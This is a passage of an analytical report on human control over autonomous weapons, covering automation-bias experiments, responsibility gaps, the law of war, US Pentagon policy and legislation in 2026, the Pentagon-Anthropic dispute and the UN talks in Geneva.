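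To control a weapon, a commander must also understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss the scholar Roorda's proposal that NATO's existing procedures for choosing targets and weapons can provide enough control before launch. They agree that a person can control an event from far away and long beforehand, but doubt that commanders would know enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to assess, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it will be used, whether staff could switch it off immediately, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well trained its operators are. A procedure can require the general to consider these questions, but can't ensure that the general knows the answers.

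### When waiting costs lives

Time to judge a target helps only if waiting is reasonably safe, and it isn't for a ship under missile attack. Horowitz notes that the US Navy used the Phalanx gun in the Red Sea to protect its ships from missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. A crew that studied every target before firing might be killed by a missile it hadn't studied yet.

Whether to fire without checking depends on what else the target could be. Say that a radar track is either an enemy missile that would kill five people or a friendly aircraft, and that there is no time to find out which. The interceptor is equally likely to hit either. If lives are all that matter, firing is the better choice as long as the chance that the track is friendly stays below a certain level:

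Break-even chance = 5 ÷ (5 + number of people on the aircraft)

The break-even chance is 71 percent for a fighter with a crew of two, but only 3 percent for an airliner carrying 150 people. The same delay could therefore be a deadly mistake or an essential precaution, depending on the airspace. Treating killing someone as worse than failing to save someone, as many people do, would lower both figures.

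When Ukraine's interceptor drones hunt other drones, waiting is dangerous and a mistake often does little harm. Nobody is aboard the target, though people may be underneath it. According to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (August 2026), these interceptors account for nearly 30 percent of aerial kills, with success rates of up to 95 percent when AI assists them. The defence ministry still requires a person to verify the target in the final stages of an interception. This check is most useful where friendly aircraft or drones may be nearby.

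The harm caused by delay is a good reason to accept less control in some kinds of defence, but it doesn't show that the person still has control.

### People misidentify targets too

In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. The crew could have prevented the attack, and the passengers would have been safer if the crew had trusted the computer.

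Supporters of human control can reply that control is different from accuracy. A driver who takes a wrong turn is still in control of the car. But this reply gives up the claim that human control always protects civilians. If a machine made far fewer mistakes than people did, keeping the decision with a person would mean accepting extra deaths for another reason, such as having someone accountable for them.

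A better reply is that an army can use both the software and a person. If the software wrongly marks 5 percent of civilian vehicles as targets, and a person looking independently would make the same mistake on 10 percent of those, both will misidentify only 0.5 percent of civilian vehicles. The army will also miss some real targets that one of the two fails to recognise. If the person instead accepts the software's answer half the time without checking, the share of civilian vehicles wrongly approved as targets rises to about 2.8 percent, more than five times as many. The value of the human check therefore depends heavily on how often people judge for themselves, which psychologists have tried to measure.

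### Experiments on automation bias

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's, and practised five times. They then had 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft in pictures with some features hidden. After most answers, they received advice said to come from a teammate, either an AI program or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

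People changed their answers 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate was about 20 percent for those who knew least about AI, 25 percent for those who knew a little more, and 16 percent for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The explanation is plausible, but the measure counts changes for the better as well as for the worse. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice questions right, barely better than chance, and someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice. The study is therefore a useful baseline for who takes a machine's advice, but weaker evidence about how often machines mislead people who are competent at the task.

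Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could work out the answer from the picture.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of all trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public, but those trials include ones in which the AI was right. Kahn and colleagues estimate that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI.

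The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, and conclude that people distrusted good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. The 45 percent figure is probably too high. The cadets' results come from 516 trials, and the advice should have been right in about half of them, or 258. The researchers count 229 rejections of correct advice, which would mean that the cadets rejected almost nine in ten pieces of good advice. But these cadets had answered 77 percent of the practice questions correctly, so the count seems to include many cases in which a cadet had already given the correct answer and kept it.

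The lower rate of automation bias is more convincing, though its cause is uncertain. West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about making decisions in combat. But the cadets were also better at the task than the public, took the test three years later and had chosen a military career. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference. Encouragingly, cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or program, had supposedly been tested extensively.

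People deferred much more in a different experiment. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had 135 people take part in a simulated drone mission. Each person saw eight aerial images for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the person had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with the answer at random. The person could then change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

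When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from 72 percent to 54 percent, although the robot had told them that it could make mistakes. People who felt less sure of their first answer were more likely to change it.

The two experiments most likely got different results because West Point's cadets could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features, while Holbrook and colleagues gave people nothing to check it against except a fading memory. An officer with a fresh picture of a suspected rocket launcher can check the advice as the cadets could, but one who sees only a name and a score is closer to the position of Holbrook's participants. The researchers did not try to imitate real targeting, so the 58 percent figure should not be applied directly to it, but it is a warning about asking people to approve what they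 cannot verify.

Military training gave less protection when the question was moral. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in a simulated command centre. The cadets then faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice. The five options ranged from saving all the civilians, with six million deaths, to saving all the soldiers, with four million deaths.

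After the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and the human adviser were almost equally persuasive. The experiment had no group that received no advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway when asked again. Even so, the result raises doubts about the conditions listed at the start of the argument. The cadets had all the facts and full authority to refuse, yet about half changed their choice after advice that told them nothing new about the situation.

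In all four experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw any advice, which probably made them look more independent than they would be at work. A Bumblebee drone's pilot often sees the software's green square around a vehicle before noticing the vehicle. People probably find it harder to disagree with a suggestion when they have not yet formed an opinion. Armies could copy the experiments by making an officer record an identification before the software shows its own, though this would take time.

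Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of these errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose that a program makes ten mistakes in 100 cases and an alert operator catches eight of them, so two get through. An improved program makes only one mistake in 100 cases, but its operator has come to trust it and catches only a fifth of its mistakes. Fewer mistakes now get through, an average of 0.8 in 100 cases. But the operator, who still has a veto, used to prevent eight mistakes in every 100 cases and now prevents one in every 500.

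None of these studies tested soldiers in combat or tired officers in a headquarters. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed more senior officers at two American war colleges about their trust in AI, but their answers don't show how often they would catch a mistake. The West Point test also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the software raised no alarm.

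### A country fighting for survival

Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible", and that international law will always clash with this to some extent. In the Ukrainian version of the argument, Russia threatens the country's existence and jamming stops drones that need an operator's approval, so Ukraine may have to use drones that don't need it. Ukrainians would die if the country gave up such weapons, and most of the people who recommend doing so live somewhere safer.

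This is hard to dispute as a prediction, but it works as a justification only if Ukraine needs drones that choose their own targets. Ukraine has alternatives in fibre-optic cables and target lock, though both have limits. There may be attacks that only a drone choosing its own target could carry out, and the argument applies only to those.

Who bears the risk also matters. Ukrainians may accept danger to themselves to survive as a nation, but a drone that picks the wrong target may kill civilians in an occupied village, many of them also Ukrainian, who had no say in the decision.

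The developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy described an extreme example, a test of ten "Terminator" drones. He said of such a drone that "everything it sees will be killed". According to UNITED24 Media, operators later flew other drones to the area and found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. If his account is accurate, the choice of area was almost the only protection for anyone else, because the inspection came too late to save a civilian who was there.

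More than four years into the full-scale war, Ukraine's defence ministry still prohibited fully autonomous operation, according to the same article. This is evidence against the view that a country fighting for its survival has no choice but to allow it. The article also says that Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the prohibition may be an internal rule that the ministry could change quickly. Ukraine also has a practical reason to keep such rules, because it depends on allies who care about them.

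Hoskins also argues that human control is already an illusion because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine. If he is right, removing the operator would lose very little. The experiments only partly support him. People often deferred to the machine when they had no evidence to check, but the West Point cadets resisted most of the wrong advice when they could look for themselves. This suggests that armies can make human control more real by giving operators evidence and time, although a front-line drone team may have little of either.

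### Who answers when nobody intended the harm?

Imagine a drone's software mistakes an ambulance for an armoured vehicle and the drone destroys it. The programmers knew about this weakness and described it in the manual. The commander had read a summary that left it out, and had been told the area was free of civilians. Nobody intended to hit an ambulance or was obviously reckless.

Horowitz would hold the commander who authorised the attack responsible, which has the advantage of making responsibility clear in advance. Commanders already answer for subordinates whose mistakes they didn't intend, and a commander who expects to answer for a weapon has a reason to ask hard questions about it.

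Several philosophers and lawyers think that such cases can leave a responsibility gap, in which nobody deserves the blame for a serious wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how one could arise. The programmers understand the machine's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they expect commanders to make the important decisions. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine, because they have too little training. No one person has both the necessary knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so nobody meets the tracing condition.

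Part of the disagreement is about what "responsible" means. An army can decide beforehand that a commander will answer for a weapon's mistakes, and can dismiss the commander or compensate the victims. Criminal guilt usually requires more, such as knowledge or intention, so a rule that names the commander as responsible doesn't establish it. If a court convicted the commander in the ambulance case of a serious crime, it might be punishing the commander for a fault that only the programmers could have seen.

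Another approach is to hold people other than the operator responsible. Article 36 wants accountability to extend to the people who make and maintain the technology and those who supply information about the target area. Kahn and colleagues add that if an army's procedures tell staff to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, senior leaders are at fault, not an operator's bias. They reason similarly about Israel's Lavender program. They doubt the reports that officers had only seconds to decide, and point instead to the level of confidence that commanders accepted.

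This approach fits many accidents better than a search for one guilty person. The inquiry into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, for instance, found faults in equipment, communications and training. But responsibility shared among hundreds of people may not influence any of them. An army could reduce this risk by giving named people specific duties before a weapon enters service, so that one officer answers for the tests, another for the training and a third for the decision to use the weapon in a particular place.

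How people assign blame also affects whether an operator will use a veto. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (2024) describes an experiment about a drone strike that could prevent a terrorist attack but might kill a child. Participants held a human pilot far more responsible for cancelling the strike than for launching it, but blamed artificial agents about equally for either choice. If superiors react the same way, a pilot who doubts the software has a personal reason to let the attack go ahead.

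Operators and designers also have duties before anything goes wrong. Van den Hoven argues that airline pilots must check in advance whether their aircraft's automated systems will let them do what they ought to do in an emergency, or have someone check for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven infer that designers must make such a check possible. An air defence operator should therefore be able to find out, before a shift begins, how often the software has labelled friendly aircraft as hostile and what the warning signs were. If the manufacturer has never measured this, or the army keeps it from the crew, the operator can stop a launch but has little basis for deciding when to do so.

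## What the rules require of these systems

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose their own targets. The law of war still covers them, because it governs every attack, whatever the weapon. Its main rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but the basic rules bind them as customary law, which develops from the consistent practice of states.

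The law places these duties on people, not on drones. A commander who launches a drone that selects its own target must therefore fulfil these duties before the launch, or make sure that someone can still do so during the flight.

### What the law asks of a commander

The rule of distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objects. If an attacker is unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. A commander who leaves the choice to software needs good evidence that it can tell military from civilian in the area it will search. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A drone that recognizes tanks only by their outlines would still attack one whose crew were waving a white flag, because the tank's outline would not change.

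Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law sets no ratio, so someone has to judge what is excessive. Suppose a drone will search for a rocket launcher that is equally likely to be at any of ten sites. Nine are in open country, and the tenth is beside a block of flats, where a strike would kill about 40 people. The expected number of deaths is therefore 0.1 × 40 = 4.

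A commander might accept four deaths to destroy the launcher but consider 40 clearly excessive. If the whole search counts as one attack, the average of four deaths could make it look proportionate, even though the drone will kill either nobody or about 40 people. Leaving the tenth site out of the search area reduces the chance of finding the launcher by a tenth and removes all of the expected deaths.

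Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Commanders must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, and must call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time available.

The duty to call off an attack does not ban weapons that cannot be recalled once fired, such as artillery shells. But attackers must also consider the risk to civilians when choosing a weapon. If two drones could destroy the same launcher and only one can be called off in flight, a commander has a legal reason to use that one near houses.

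Finally, Article 36 of the protocol requires parties to review each new weapon to determine whether the law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. A review can go out of date quickly if software does the targeting. Bumblebee teams in Ukraine download new software between missions, and the protocol doesn't specify how large a change makes a drone a new weapon that needs another review.

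### The Pentagon's own requirements

American weapons must also comply with the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

The Pentagon has not defined an "appropriate" level of human judgement. American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the right level varies with the situation, according to Tan in Just Security. Some flexibility makes sense in a policy that covers both ships' guns and attack drones, but it makes a breach hard to prove. A commander who only chose the search area could claim to have exercised judgement, just as an operator who studied a target for ten minutes has.

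The directive also requires testers to try each weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The controls must make clear to a trained operator what the machine will do, what the operator has to do, and how to switch functions off. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work. The armed services must certify that operators are trained to use the weapon lawfully.

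The U.S. Department of Defense wants the risk of hitting unintended targets reduced to "acceptable levels", but says this does not mean avoiding all risk by never attacking. It gives no figure for what is acceptable, so a tester who measures a system's error rate has no published standard to compare it with.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before troops receive them. In the first round, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer, must all approve the weapon. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

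Weapons for four kinds of use are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend staffed bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by equipment such as missiles
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and ships on operations against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal and non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

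### A missile battery and a radar hunter under review

The table applies these rules to two weapons. The first is a Patriot battery under IBCS in automatic mode, defending a staffed airbase against missiles. The second is a Harpy with no data link, bought by the US and launched at a region 200 kilometres away.

| Question | Patriot under IBCS | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Can it select and engage targets without further input? | Yes | Yes |
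| Can an operator step in? | Yes, by vetoing a launch | No |
| Is it local defence against a sudden or massed attack? | Yes | No |
| Does it need senior review? | No | Yes |

The Patriot battery still needs testing, a legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying a weapon. Its exemption depends on its intended use, so a system intended only to stop missiles could qualify and still hit something else by mistake, as Patriot did in 2003. The system would lose the exemption if the base were unstaffed, although a mistake there would be just as deadly for a passing aircrew.

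The three senior officials would have to approve Harpy before any American unit could use it. They would have to confirm that it had performed reliably in realistic tests, which should include decoy transmitters, and that engineers could reprogram it quickly if it behaved unexpectedly. They would also need evidence that commanders understood its limits.

The U.S. Department of Defense might skip one useful check if it bought Harpy as a finished weapon. The department requires two reviews for a weapon that it develops and then fields, one before development and one before fielding, which implies that an off-the-shelf purchase needs only the second. Only the first review explicitly includes the question of whether the design and planned use account for risks to "non-targets", such as an airport's radar. Officials could still raise that question in the second review, because it covers the law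 of war.

A software update can also change whether a weapon needs senior review. A Switchblade that always waits for an operator's approval is exempt. If AeroVironment added a mode in which it was meant to choose targets alone, it would need review even if soldiers never switched that mode on. This is a sensible way to handle autonomous features that may go unused, but it depends on what the designers intend, so software that could choose targets might escape review if nobody describes it as an autonomous mode.

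### A policy that bans no class of weapon

A weapon can fail the review, but Horowitz told Breaking Defense in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, summarises a provision that would require the Pentagon to tell Congress about any such waiver within 30 days, including the reasons for it and how long it would last.

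Outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is in practice, or whether it has stopped several bad weapons or never examined any. According to Breaking Defense (2023), officials said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that when reporters asked again after the rewrite, a Pentagon spokesperson would not discuss any particular weapon. Tan knew of no report by July 2026 that the US had fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, but also knew of no direct official denial.

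### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Donald Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. There appears to be no reliable public report that the Pentagon had issued the update by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. That text could already be out of date, because the Pentagon may have issued the update without announcing it.

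Trump's instructions are in tension. He wants the armed forces to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and the senior review is an obvious candidate for removal. But he also requires all the AI they adopt to be controllable, which he defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". Under a strict reading, this would rule out an attack drone that uses AI to find its own target and has no link to an operator, making it a tighter rule than any in the 2023 directive. A looser reading would let an army take corrective action after the mission by fixing the software for the next one. The looser reading is more likely because the memorandum is meant to speed up adoption.

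Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, asked the Pentagon how the new version would prevent friendly fire, including from software that recommends targets. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks. He also pointed out that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident, in the hope that an allied country would respond by closing its bases or airspace to American forces. That risk is a practical reason for testing, even for officials with no interest in arms control.

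### What Congress has proposed

Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona wants to put requirements for human control into law because the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive but cannot repeal a statute. The *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (Kelly, 2026) would require the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, to certify any weapon that can select and engage targets without human supervision before troops receive it. Testers would have to attack the system with jamming and false signals, and test it again after any significant software update.

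Moving the decision from policy officials to testers should make it harder to approve a weapon just because it is urgently wanted. But the certification would not cover a weapon that an operator merely supervises, even if the operator has only five seconds per missile. Kelly also weakens several design rules with qualifications. For example, operators must be able to step in or stop an attack "when appropriate given system design", so a manufacturer could argue that its drone was designed to work without a link and that stepping in was never appropriate.

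His most useful proposal may be a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on the reports that pilots file about safety problems. It would include cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if no attack followed. Weapons would also have to record their targeting data and the operator's actions. These records could show how carefully operators check the software's suggestions.

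Parts of this bill went into the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act, the annual bill that sets military policy and spending limits. The committee finished the draft on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law, require ways to intervene or end an attack, and create a similar record of incidents. It would also forbid autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from helping to choose nuclear targets. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

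The draft assigns much of the work to DOT&E. In the same year, the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. A testing requirement will achieve little if the office has too few people to carry it out.

The committee's text could become law only after the full Senate and the House of Representatives agreed on one version and the president signed it. It is unclear whether the provisions on autonomous weapons survived this process, so the June draft alone does not show that they are law.

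### A command built for speed

The same draft recommended a command for robotic and autonomous systems, and the Pentagon soon announced one. According to CSIS, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Congress in April 2026 that there would be a "sub-unified command for autonomous warfare", which would sit under an existing headquarters. By 30 September the plan had expanded to a full combatant command, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th, Peniston (2026) reported in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*.

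Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to both buy and use drones, so that soldiers and engineers can adapt them quickly. He set a target date of 1 October 2027 and put a team called Project Agincourt in charge of the preparations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A memo of 30 November gave the team until 7 January to send Trump a nominee for commander. The Pentagon still planned to discuss the necessary powers with Congress in December, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if legislation did not come (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

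According to the memo, the command's approved mission is to build uncrewed forces quickly and cheaply. The published wording does not mention human judgement, but the directive would apply to the new commander as it does to the others. Without senior approval, combatant commanders may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions.

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. Frequent software updates will make that rule harder to follow. If engineers update a drone model's recognition software every two weeks and one update in five counts as substantial, three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to approve the same model about five times a year, counting only the reviews required before fielding. They could do this for one model but hardly for 50. The Pentagon could approve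 a range of changes in advance, which would work if testers had examined the whole range. It could also set the threshold for a substantial change so high that few updates would need review.

### Can a supplier refuse?

Companies can set limits that governments do not. Anthropic's terms barred the US military from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed both limits, according to the Arms Control Association.

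In response, Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule out such weapons permanently. Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans to use Claude that way, but that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Trump later addressed the government's concern in his June memorandum, which requires the armed forces to ensure that no company can disable an AI system they depend on or prevent its use.

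The government has good reason to want software that its supplier cannot switch off, because losing a headquarters' software in the middle of a battle would put soldiers in danger, and voters cannot remove a company's chief executive. But "any lawful use" is a weak limit on autonomous weapons in particular, because American policy bans none of them and the Pentagon can change that policy itself. Anthropic's concerns about reliability also deserved a hearing, since a developer may know about faults that a buyer has not found.

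The Pentagon could insist that nobody cut off a system without notice and still accept a written condition on how the system is used. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) describes the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with companies that want to limit the government's use of their products. The White House text is somewhat narrower. It covers companies that have repeatedly acted against the policy, and it allows exceptions of up to a year. A supplier considering a similar condition would still have reason to expect trouble.

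Even if it had been enforceable, Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have ruled out Claude's reported role in targeting during the war with Iran, because officers approved the targets that Maven proposed.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's current expert group, led by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had ten days of meetings in 2026, in March and from 31 August to 4 September. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, the group was to draft elements of an agreement "by consensus", without deciding in advance whether the result would be binding.

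Acheson (2026) reports in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that the chair revised the draft, known as the rolling text, before the March session and presented the changes to observers in January. Under the draft, states would prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and would regulate the rest. The prohibition adds little, since using such a weapon is already illegal. The regulations could add much more, for instance by limiting how large an area a weapon may search or for how long.

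Support for a treaty is broad. According to the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 states supported a UN General Assembly resolution calling for the draft to be completed "with a view to future negotiation". In September 2025, 42 states declared they were ready to start negotiating on the basis of the text.

Some of the strongest military powers are less willing to accept new binding rules. The United States has long argued that existing law is enough and has preferred voluntary commitments, such as the declaration on military AI it launched in 2023. Russia also considers existing law sufficient and has opposed a binding treaty. China has expressed support for a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but in a 2018 paper it defined them so narrowly that a weapon counted only if nobody could stop it once it had started. That definition would exclude an IBCS battery in automatic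 mode and a drone with a working recall command.

The group works by consensus, so any one of these states can block a result. An agreement reached this way would be more valuable because the countries that build the weapons would have accepted it. The rule also makes it easy for a country that benefits from delay to stall the talks.

The expert group's mandate ended in 2026, and the next decision fell to the convention's review conference, scheduled for 16 to 20 November (Reaching Critical Will, *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*). In August, Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) urged the conference to authorise negotiations on a legal instrument, and argued that armies were already deploying autonomous weapons in Ukraine. It is unclear whether the conference authorised the negotiations.

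Authorisation would only begin the negotiations, which the same states could delay. Supporters could instead negotiate without those states, either through the General Assembly, where a majority can decide, or at a separate conference. Governments used separate conferences to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty.
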